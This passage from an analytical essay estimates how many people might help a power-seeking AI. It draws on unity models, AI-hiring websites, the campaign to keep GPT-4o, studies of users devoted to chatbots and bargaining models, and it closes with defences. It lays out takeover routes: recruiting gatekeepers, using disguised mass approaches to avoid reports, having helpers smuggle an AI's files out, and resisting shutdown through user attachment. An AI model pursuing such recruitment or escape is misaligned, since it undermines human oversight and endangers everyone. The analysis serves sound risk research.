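| 1 | five times | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | two and a half times | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 5 | equal | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | half | 0.33 | about 0.001 |

The defenders have the same total strength in every row. They probably win against an enemy with twice their resources if they are united, but have about a one in a thousand chance of winning if they are split into ten parts.

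Defenders split into two parts do slightly better than a single united force, because the second part can keep fighting after a first defeat that would have lost a united force the war. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent. With ten opposing parts, that means an opponent about two and a half times as strong as the defenders. Against a weaker opponent, a little division is safer.

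### When joining forces repays its cost

Unity costs something, and each member has to decide whether to pay. Let c be a member's cost of joining, b the benefit per year if their side wins, and d the rate at which they discount the future. Joining is worthwhile if

(b/c) × (q₁ − q₀) / (e^d − 1) > 1

where q₀ is the chance of winning without greater unity and q₁ is the chance with it.

In the example, uniting five parts into one raises the chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.80. A patient member, who discounts the future at 5% a year, should be willing to give up as much as about nine years' worth of the benefit for that, while an impatient one, who discounts it at 50%, should give up less than nine months' worth. But when a side in ten parts merges into nine, the chance of winning rises by less than 0.002, and even the patient member should give up only about two weeks' worth. A badly divided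 side may never start to unite, because the first steps gain almost nothing and most of the benefit comes later.

Members' beliefs about the enemy matter as much as their patience. If the patient member in the first case thought the opponents were twenty times as strong instead of twice, uniting all five parts would seem worth only three or four days of benefit. Park and Tegmark call such people defeatist. They want their side to win but see no point in making sacrifices. People who think the enemy is weak won't make them either.

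Collaborationists expect to gain from the enemy's victory, so b is negative for them. They would refuse to join even if joining required no sacrifice. In practice they may be hard to tell from defeatists, since both stay out. But evidence that the enemy can be beaten could bring in defeatists, while collaborationists would need to be persuaded that the enemy's victory would hurt them, as the Tlaxcalans might have needed to be in 1519.

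Park and Tegmark assume that any member can veto greater unity, so one collaborationist could keep everybody else divided. This is too pessimistic for most real alliances. Cortés didn't need every city to join him, and states could agree on limits for AI without waiting for every state to sign.

### What the model leaves out

Park and Tegmark support their argument with military history, but the examples mix different kinds of division. In North Africa, a British force of 36,000 defeated 150,000 Italians in the winter of 1940–41 and took 130,000 prisoners. The Italians belonged to one army under one government, but their positions were too far apart to help each other. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, an alliance of four countries beat the Ottoman Empire, a single state that had split its own forces.

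Because battles come one at a time, the model also oddly makes a united attacker less dangerous to divided defenders than a divided attacker. If the attackers in the example fought as a single force instead of ten, the ten divided defenders would have a 5% chance of winning instead of 0.1%, because one lucky victory would end the war. An AI running as many copies fits neither case, since it could lose one copy without much harm and the copies might still act together.

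The model also assumes that no one learns from a defeat or gains strength from a victory, and that the odds are the same in the last battle as in the first. Park and Tegmark offer versions in which luck matters more or a side has an advantage on its own ground, but each side's total strength stays fixed in these too.

That assumption fits Mexico worst, because most of the army that took Tenochtitlan joined Cortés after he landed. The formula gives a rough idea of the effect of changing sides. Five equal defending parts facing ten opposing parts of the same size have a 33% chance. If one of the five goes home, the chance falls to 29%. If it instead joins the enemy and strengthens all ten opposing parts equally, the chance falls to 17%. On these numbers, persuading a wavering ally to stay neutral would prevent most of the damage its defection would have done.

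## How people respond to AI systems today

Unlike Cortés's allies, who knew they were choosing a side in a war, people who deal with AI systems today seldom think they are taking sides. But some already take paid work from AI agents, campaign to keep a favourite model running or argue that AI should one day be in charge. Very little of this is collaboration, because nobody has shown that the systems involved were trying to take power. Still, these responses give some idea of which motives a power-seeking AI could appeal to.

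### Paid work for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people for physical jobs. The site holds the fee until whoever posted the job approves the worker's proof that it was done. In December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though some may be duplicates or belong to people who never looked for work there.

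*Hire a human*, an El País article (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes a job listing in Porto that told the worker to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. It paid €9 and gave no reason, and somebody did it. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 by standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The sign was misleading, because Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site, had offered the money.

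People seem to post most of the jobs. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings collected on 31 May 2026. The site labelled 676 of them (87%) as posted by humans, 72 by an agent or bot, and 31 by "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

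But the labels aren't reliable. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of the 303 February listings they examined had reached the site through connections meant for software, and all 99 were labeled "human". People can use these connections too and may have posted some of the listings, but an applicant had no way to tell. Somebody who objected to working for an AI couldn't have used the label to avoid it.

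The 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications on a site that advertised itself as a place for AI agents to hire people, so the possibility of an AI employer evidently hadn't put the applicants off. The applications don't show what share of people would be willing to work for an AI, because those who dislike the idea would never have registered. Neither study tracked which applicants accepted a job or what they believed about the employer. Requesters had cancelled 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings by the time of the count, so many of the advertised jobs may never have happened.

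Nearly half of the listings required the worker to do something in the physical world, and 31% required proof of identity. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label, though a few requesters who posted many listings could explain the difference. YeckehZaare found that the more intrusive jobs received slightly fewer applications, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for how long each listing had been public.

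The Porto job is good evidence that somebody will do a harmless, legal task for a stranger without knowing its purpose. An AI seeking video of a particular building could post almost the same job, much as recruiters of saboteurs have started people off by asking for photographs. But the Porto job is poor evidence of how people would respond to plainly harmful jobs, or to an employer they know is hostile.

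### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and withdrew it from most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model for good, and it did so on 13 February despite a larger protest.

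*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Speakers of other languages felt attached too. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

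*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers both protests with a much larger collection of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, gathered between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified by another OpenAI model. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a post could count under two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
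|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its way of talking and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights to choice, information and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but most of these posts didn't mention it. Many objected to how OpenAI had behaved. Lai found talk of rights in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, in 15% of the others, and in 52% of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". A company that switched off a dangerous AI without explaining itself could therefore face opposition from people who weren't attached to the AI but resented the decision.

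An explanation might not have helped much either. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, in effect a warning about the older model. But the most common theme in Wu's collection was distrust of the company and complaints about how it had responded. Developers will often be the first to know that a model is dangerous, and some of its users may be unwilling to believe them.

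Many campaigners also didn't want a substitute. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Only about 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai argues that people who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model couldn't take it to another service, so they could only pressure OpenAI.

The campaign was small. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it probably understates the model's popularity, because only subscribers could choose it. Still, OpenAI attributed its first reversal to feedback from "a subset" of its subscribers, so a small share of its customers was enough to bring back a model it had already withdrawn.

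*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this kind of attachment a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. A laboratory would find it harder to shut down a misbehaving AI if thousands of paying customers were defending it. But when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it had a commercial reason to please subscribers and no reason to think the model was trying to escape control. It later retired the model again despite a bigger protest.

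The campaigners were also asking for something legal, and writing a post involves almost no effort or risk. We can't infer from their numbers how many would have broken the law for GPT-4o, or would have kept defending it if it had been caught seeking power.

### Devotion

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who had psychologically harmful experiences with chatbots. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person. Several worried that the company would erase it, and some invented rituals and coded messages to preserve their chatbot's memory and check that it was still the same one.

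One user asked a chatbot to write a message that would maintain its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user then pasted the chatbot's message into conversation after conversation, improving it along the way. This is about the closest the evidence comes to someone helping an AI against its developer. Someone with access to the model's files could have done far more than paste text into a chat window.

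Some users turned against the people who made a chatbot because they feared losing it. One came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed. When a user threatened to kill people at a company he blamed for the death of his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

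These people were in serious distress, and most of them would be little use to an AI that needed discreet, dependable helpers. They are also unrepresentative, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases. Others must have gone unreported, but more than a billion people use AI, so such cases are probably rare.

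Milder forms of devotion could matter more. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes online "spiralism" communities formed around the idea of a digital awakening. The paper suggests that for most people such a change in outlook may never become an illness and may even feel good. These believers could hold ordinary jobs, some in sensitive places, and they already know how to find one another.

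The best figures on how common intense devotion to AI is come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In some of them, users called the AI "Master" or "owner", wrote things like "I submit", and asked its permission for decisions about their daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety. According to The Decoder, users treated the AI as an authority in this way in about one conversation in 3,900 and showed emotional attachment in one in 1,200, which would be roughly 400 and 1,250 conversations in the sample.

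These rates count conversations, so a single devoted user could be counted many times. Some of the submission may also have been sexual role play, which is weak evidence of whether the person would obey the AI in anything else. But the conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered most likely to undermine users' judgement had a higher user approval rate than conversations in general. A company that trained its models to please users might unintentionally strengthen this kind of dependence.

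### People who would welcome AI successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, has said that people shouldn't resist succession by AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single government or agreed view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people could choose to see the AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

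Even if all four steps are right, they only show that succession will happen. Whether people should welcome it depends on what the successors are like. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Someone who thinks AI systems might not be conscious has a strong reason to resist them, however intelligent they are. Critics can also deny that succession is inevitable. Park and Tegmark argue that powerful people with a stake in AI present the transition as inevitable, which discourages others from opposing it.

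Some people who favour AI successors would accept only certain AIs. In *A Worthy Successor*, the writer Daniel Faggella describes an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future. By that standard, people should oppose an AI that falls short. A power-seeking AI would therefore have good reason to appear worthy, and its supporters might have no reliable way to check whether it is.

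Nobody seems to have counted the people who hold such views. The number might not matter much if some of them run AI companies or have access to the most advanced models. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life.

In November 2026, a public dispute arose over a related question, whether humans should hand decision-making power to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand this power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both supported keeping humans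 in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected Axios's account of his views. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

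Wang and Altman run competitors of Anthropic, so they had a commercial interest in the argument as well as a principled one. The employees' reported view is also much weaker than a willingness to collaborate. A person can think society should eventually choose to give a trustworthy AI more authority and still be horrified by an AI that takes authority without permission. But these employees are potential gatekeepers, and one who already believes AI should decide more might need less persuading that a particular system should be allowed to.

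### Surveys about AI in government

Some members of the public would also give AI political power. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. The university's *European Tech Insights* reported that 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were opposed.

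The question combined two proposals, so someone who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without much confidence in AI. It also did not specify who would control the AI or whether voters could remove it. People answered more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so many had probably never talked with a capable AI system. The result is better evidence of dissatisfaction with parliaments than of support for rule by AI. An AI could still benefit from that dissatisfaction, just as Cortés benefited from hostility to the Aztecs.

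### Obeying a machine

Experiments suggest that people obey machines less readily than they obey other people, but that many still do. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had participants rename computer files by hand. The task was dull, the batches kept growing, and whenever somebody wanted to stop, the experimenter told them to continue. When the experimenter was human, 12 of 14 people (86%) kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of 13 (46%) when it was a small humanoid robot. Some of those six argued with the robot but continued anyway.

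*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, that compared how far people followed unethical instructions from a human supervisor and from an AI one. Participants consistently followed the AI less, including in a final experiment where their choices affected their pay. This was partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. The difference also varied with participants' age and their general tendency to comply without dissent.

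This is moderately reassuring about an AI that gives orders openly. But if people resist an AI supervisor because it seems mindless, their resistance could weaken as AI systems come to seem more like people. The users in Moore and colleagues' study all treated their chatbots as persons, so they had already lost this reason to resist.

An AI may also do better by giving advice than by giving orders. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib, Köbis and colleagues had participants roll a die in private and paid them based on the result they reported, so they could profit by lying. Some participants first read advice that encouraged dishonesty, which made them lie more. Advice from a language model had as much effect as advice from a person, even when participants knew the source. Advice to be honest had no effect from either source. The dishonest advice presumably worked because it gave people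 an excuse for something they were already tempted to do.

In ordinary use, some people follow an AI's advice exactly. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages with little or no change, and came back for the next one. The scripts included emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait. Some users later regretted it, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me". Clear signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only snapshots of what people do, so it would miss anyone who had regrets but never told Claude.

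### Loyalty to humans and to teammates

If people saw AI as a common opponent, they might feel closer to one another. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested a version of this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants. Participants reminded of robot workers showed less prejudice towards people of other races and religions. They were more willing to accept such people as leaders or relatives, and paid them more equally in a simulated economy. They seemed to think of themselves more as members of one human group.

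These people were thinking about robots in general. They weren't giving anything up to oppose a particular machine, and no robot was offering some of them a better deal than others. When AI began to threaten real incomes, people were less united. Park and Tegmark describe how digital artists reacted to image generators in 2022. Some saw a threat to their livelihoods and wanted to fight. Others thought the danger was exaggerated, and one who was undecided doubted that people could change the outcome. Within a year, the images had improved so much that many artists lost income. Park and Tegmark cite only a few social media posts to illustrate these reactions, but they make a plausible case that workers in other fields also waited instead of helping the artists.

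People may also feel loyal to a particular machine that is on their side. In *Teammates First*, Fraune, Šabanović and Smith (2017) had people compete in teams that contained both humans and robots. Participants treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team. Fraune repeated the result with 81 people in *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), where one measure of how participants treated other players was how loud a noise blast they chose to give them. Participants preferred humans to robots within the same team, but being on the same team mattered more than being human. Their responses to robots were also more like their responses to people when the robots were humanlike rather than mechanical-looking.

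Playing a brief game with noise blasts against strangers is very different from committing treason. But the participants had known their robot teammates for less than an hour, while many employees now work with the same AI system every day. A person could dislike AI in general and still side with an AI system that has helped them for years, particularly against a rival company or a foreign government.

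## Estimating how many people would help an AI

Nobody has yet seen people decide whether to help an AI take power, so any estimate has to start from cases that only partly resemble that decision. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a method for problems like this in *Intuitive Prediction*. They thought forecasters paid too much attention to the details of the case at hand and too little to what had happened in similar cases. For example, scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when their earlier projects ran late.

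Kahneman and Tversky's method starts with the average for similar cases and adjusts it toward the forecaster's own estimate, moving further when the forecaster's judgement is more reliable. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books average 4,000. He believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. They suggested this method to improve practice, but nobody had systematically tested it.

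An estimate of collaboration with an AI can follow the same idea:

1. Choose the kind of help, and state what people know about the AI.
2. Find the historical measure that matches it best.
3. Adjust for the differences between an AI and a human power.
4. Give a range.
5. State what evidence would change it.

### Matching the measure to the help

| Help the AI needs | Closest measure | What the measure counts | Main weakness |
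|---|---|---|---|
| Labour that keeps industry running | Workers whose output Germany could use | Share of all workers | An army stood behind the demands |
| Access from gatekeepers it approaches | Dutch mayors whom the purge boards faulted | Share of people asked | The occupier already ruled the country |
| Access from gatekeepers who volunteer | Americans who spied | Known cases per year | Many spies may never have been caught |
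| Information about opponents | East German informers | Share of the population at one time | The Stasi chose how many to recruit |
| Small jobs done for strangers | Saboteurs whom Russia hired online | People caught or identified | Nobody knows how many ignored an offer |

These measures have different units, so a forecaster can't average them or pick whichever looks most typical. The choice of starting point can affect his estimate more than anything he does afterwards. Suppose he guesses that 2% of the gatekeepers an AI approached would help it, and gives such guesses a predictability of 0.3. The Dutch boards faulted about a third of the mayors, and starting from 33% gives an estimate of about 24%. If he instead started from espionage in a country the spymaster doesn't control, and 1% of the people spies approached there agreed to help (an invented figure, because nobody has counted the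 refusals), his estimate would be 1.3%.

The mayors are the better comparison for an AI that already governs, and espionage for one that still has to hide. Either number is defensible if a forecast doesn't specify which kind of AI it covers.

### Reasons to expect more help

An AI could give far more people individual attention than any intelligence service can. The several hundred million copies that Karnofsky imagines on Cold Takes would amount to one for every ten to twenty working-age adults in the world. Even a tiny success rate could produce many helpers. If the AI approached ten million people and one in ten thousand agreed, it would have a thousand helpers.

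But if one in a hundred reported the approach, the authorities would also have 100,000 reports. Mass recruitment therefore suits an AI that can hide its identity. If each message seems to come from a different small company, most people who dislike the offer will take it for an ordinary scam, and the police may not connect the reports.

An AI can also work out what each person wants, offer money to one and companionship to another, and change its approach if it isn't working. It could also befriend people before asking for help. Among Americans who began spying after 1990, friends recruited 30% of those who didn't volunteer. Many users grew attached to GPT-4o within about 15 months. Someone who had confided in an AI since childhood might find its requests harder to refuse, though nobody has yet grown up with one.

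### Reasons to expect less

An AI has no homeland, religion or relatives. Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 35% of the Americans who began spying after 1990, so an AI that could not appeal to such loyalties might recruit about a third fewer people. The reduction would be smaller if people became loyal to the AI itself or to the idea of AI successors.

This difference matters less for people who want help against an enemy. The Tlaxcalans had no nation or faith in common with Cortés either.

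The threat to everyone's survival has no close parallel in the occupations. Germany murdered millions of people, but it needed most of the French alive and working, and a French official who cooperated could reasonably expect to survive. A person who thinks an AI may kill everyone has no such expectation. To knowingly help it for a future reward, he has to believe that it is dangerous enough to win but that he would be safe under its rule. This problem doesn't arise for people who don't believe the warnings, or for people who expect to die whatever they do and hope a deal might save their families.

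### The case that an AI would bargain

An AI may also struggle to make anyone believe its promises. Those who expect it to keep agreements usually start from the damage a war would do. The philosopher Goldstein sets out the standard model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Two sides dispute a pot of resources. If the AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the pot, then fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole pot, so some way of dividing it would give both sides more than they could expect from a war.

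The same formulas show how good the deal would be for people. The first row below uses Goldstein's own example, and the other two apply the model to a stronger AI.

| AI's chance of winning | Share a war would destroy | Least people should accept | Most the AI should leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 4% | 24% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

People now control nearly everything, so a deal that left them 3% would be an enormous loss, even though both sides would prefer it to war. A small share of a vastly richer world might still be generous, but only if the growth arrives before people have to give much up. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, they would occupy about 4% of the world's land, and farming now takes about a third.

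An AI might also not need a formal deal if it gained power through ordinary trade while people retired in comfort and slowly lost influence.

Goldstein limits the model to AI systems of roughly human-level power. If one side were much more powerful, it would lose almost nothing in a conflict and would have no reason to bargain. He compares this to people stepping on anthills.

### Why bargains might fail

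Even with human-level systems, Goldstein thinks war is a serious possibility, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose people think the odds are even, the AI thinks it has a 99% chance, and both expect a war to destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. People will demand at least 40% and the AI at least 79%, so no division satisfies both. Such a disagreement could easily arise, because test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, nobody has fought this kind of war before, and both sides have reasons to bluff. Some leaders may also assume that AI systems will always be docile and see no need to bargain.

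A second obstacle would remain even if both sides knew the odds. An AI may be much stronger next year, and it could then demand better terms. People who expect this have a reason to fight early, and an AI that expects them to do so has a reason to strike first. Gradual changes in power may allow repeated small adjustments to the terms, but AI abilities can jump suddenly. Some concessions, such as letting an AI improve itself or giving up the ability to switch it off, would also weaken people's position in every later negotiation.

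This problem is worse for an individual collaborator. Once an engineer has smuggled an AI's files out of a data centre, he has given up the one thing that made him valuable, and the AI may never need him again. He also has little way to retaliate. Goldstein points out that reciprocity works when each side can respond in kind, and the AI may have no home or family for the engineer to threaten in return.

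### Why the outcome isn't settled in advance

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, might still have selfish reasons for restraint. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers one that cares nothing for people but wants something they produce, such as zinc. He then removes people's protections in this scenario one at a time.

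While governments can punish theft at a bearable cost, the AI trades for the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of what they make, so that they stay. If there is nowhere to go, it still depends on their future output, and a patient AI will tax them instead of taking everything. Taxing is better for it when

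δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything this year, s is what it could take in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to work, T is the yearly tax, and δ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 10, s is 1 and T is 4, the AI will tax rather than take everything as long as it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

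Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI could be in a hurry if it expects its developers to find and delete it, or a newer model to replace it.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wants more then has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. He also suggests that an AI might gain by committing to restrictions on itself, such as a fixed limit on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more.

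Full plunder therefore requires that punishment, escape and patience all fail to prevent it. An AI could be powerful and misaligned without meeting these conditions, but the alternatives to full plunder can still be terrible. Thompson himself says that people generally become worse off as he removes their protections in his argument. His reasoning about taxation also applies to slavery, where an AI would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves if this raised their output.

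The argument is weakest for an AI that no longer needs people. If the AI in the example above used robots on the land it had seized and made 5 a year instead of 1, it would gain more by taking everything than by collecting a yearly tax of 4, however patient it was. Thompson suggests that if an AI didn't want people's resources, they could offer it something in exchange for limiting the damage it caused, but they would need to have something it valued.

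### What this means for recruitment

An AI can solve much of the trust problem for small jobs by paying in advance. Someone who already has the money doesn't need to trust the AI's future conduct. The AI takes the risk instead, since that person might keep the money and call the police.

An AI would find it much harder to make credible promises about life after a takeover, because people couldn't tell a sincere promise from a false one. It could build a reputation by keeping thousands of small bargains, but an AI that planned to cheat later would have the same reason to keep them.

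People sometimes accept promises they can't enforce. Darlan accepted Hitler's offer to match French concessions, although France couldn't hold him to it. The adjustment for weak promises should therefore be largest for well-informed people whom the AI asks to make an irreversible sacrifice. It should be close to zero for people who are paid first or don't know whom they are dealing with.

Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, because trade would make peace more valuable to both sides. But enforceable contracts could also make it easier for an AI to hire people, so these rights might reduce the risk of war while increasing the number of people who help an AI.

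### Illustration: tens of millions of workers

Suppose an AI needs 30 million workers, in line with one of Lee's guesses in Cotra and Lee's debate. That is about 0.4% of humanity, well below the share of Norwegians whom courts punished for collaboration or of Dutch people whom the authorities investigated. An AI might therefore seem able to find enough people easily.

But the wartime rates arose under armed control, when refusing could be dangerous and Germany looked likely to win. An AI without soldiers or robots couldn't count on the same rates. The legal figures also undercount labour, because courts mostly ignored people who had only worked for the Germans. The first problem makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

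The AI needs particular people in particular places, so the share of humanity willing to help is the wrong figure to use. If a mine requires 50 workers and only 200 people nearby can do the job, the AI needs a quarter of those 200 to help, even if it has a million sympathisers elsewhere.

A better question is how many of the people already doing these jobs would stop. If 30 million people do them now and the AI could manage with 20 million, more than a third would have to quit and stay away to defeat it. While the AI remained hidden, perhaps 90% or more would keep working, because they would have no special reason to leave. If everyone knew the AI was hostile but it couldn't force anyone to work, the share who stayed might be from 10% to 90%. Both ranges are guesses, and the second is so wide because nobody knows how many people would believe the warnings and give up their pay.

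### Illustration: a hundred gatekeepers

Suppose 100 people each have access that an AI needs, and help from any one of them would be enough. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The AI has about a 63% chance of recruiting at least one.

| Chance that each person agrees | Chance that at least one of 100 agrees |
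|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | over 99% |

No study supports the 1% figure. The estimate also needs to specify a time period, because a 1% chance each year for ten years would make at least one recruit almost certain.

Whether people decide independently matters just as much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some event, such as a financial crash or a very persuasive argument, makes each gatekeeper 10% likely to agree, and that otherwise nobody agrees. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the AI's chance of getting at least one recruit falls from 63% to 10%, while its chance of getting ten or more rises from almost zero to more than 5%. A rule that two people must act together would then give much less protection than the independent calculation implies.

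The calculation also assumes that a refusal doesn't hurt the AI's chances. Suppose the AI approaches the gatekeepers one at a time, each has a 10% chance of reporting it, and the first report ends the attempt. Its chance of finding a recruit before then is about 9%. If each gatekeeper has a 1% chance of reporting it instead, that rises to 43%. An estimate that covers only willingness to help therefore leaves out how readily people would report the AI, which could matter as much.

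### How wide the range should be

Forecasters usually give ranges that are too narrow. When people are 98% sure that a range contains the right answer, they should be wrong 2% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky report that the error rate is typically above 25%. The problem gets worse as people know less. Ranges for the distance between New Delhi and Beijing missed the true figure 28% of the time, compared with 15% for London and Tel Aviv, although the distances are about equal.

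Nobody gets to practice predicting AI takeovers the way weather forecasters practice predicting the next day's temperature. Weather forecasters do much better because they see similar conditions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right.

Telling people to widen their ranges helps little, because they don't know by how much. Kahneman and Tversky suggest starting with the spread of outcomes in similar cases and multiplying it by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the predictability score. With a score of 0.3, the range should still be about 95% as wide as the historical spread. For many kinds of help, nobody knows that spread, so the range would be partly guesswork.

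They also warn that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so. Experts can avoid this by giving separate ranges for an AI that is hidden, one that people know to be hostile, and one that already has control. If each of the hundred gatekeepers has a 0.1% to 5% chance of helping, the AI's chance of success ranges from 10% to 99%. That range is too wide to predict whether the AI would succeed, but it shows that a forecast of near-certain failure would need much stronger evidence of loyalty than anyone has.

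Some kinds of evidence would justify moving or narrowing these ranges:

- A count of the workers that AI production depends on, by job and place, would replace the guess of 30 million.
- Realistic tests of how staff respond to a disguised approach would show how many agree and how many report it.
- Proof that an AI had broken a costly promise should lower estimates of informed help, though it would matter less for people who are paid first.
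- Robots that could replace most of the workforce would reduce the number of people needed, and would also give the AI less reason to keep its word.
- An AI that looked likely to win should raise estimates of open collaboration, as German victories did in 1940.

### Common errors

One percentage can't show whether an AI could get every kind of help it needed. If 5% of people would help an AI, that would be 400 million people, far more than the workforce in the illustration, but they might not include anyone with the right password.

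Another mistake is to count only convinced supporters. Only about 5% of the recruits in the Marseille records joined the Milice purely out of conviction. For the same reason, it is wrong to dismiss the danger because few people want AI to rule.

Forecasters may also overlook people who would help an AI without ever knowing it. Karnofsky imagines workers building robots that contain hidden controls for an AI to use later. These workers could all honestly tell a pollster that they wouldn't help an AI take over, even though their work would help it do so.

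## How collaboration can be made less likely

Each defence works against some ways of helping a power-seeking AI but does little about others. The threat of prison, for example, can't deter a worker who doesn't know that the robots he builds contain hidden controls. It might deter a manager who does know, unless the AI has threatened the manager's family.

| Defence | Help it could prevent | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
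|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-risk programme | Access from a gatekeeper whose behaviour has changed | Staff, money and distrust | Nobody ever reports a colleague |
| Channel for reporting an approach | Access from gatekeepers, and jobs for strangers | Time spent on false alarms | Staff don't report test approaches |
| Two-person rule | Access from one gatekeeper acting alone | More staff and slower work | One partner approves without looking |
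| Identity checks on payments | Paid work for a hidden employer | Less privacy, and delays for honest customers | Employers switch to payments without checks |
| Duty to disclose an AI employer | Unwitting help | Paperwork for honest businesses | Almost every job carries a "human" label |
| Rules for officials, set in advance | Gradual cooperation by governments | Less room to bargain | Exceptions become routine |
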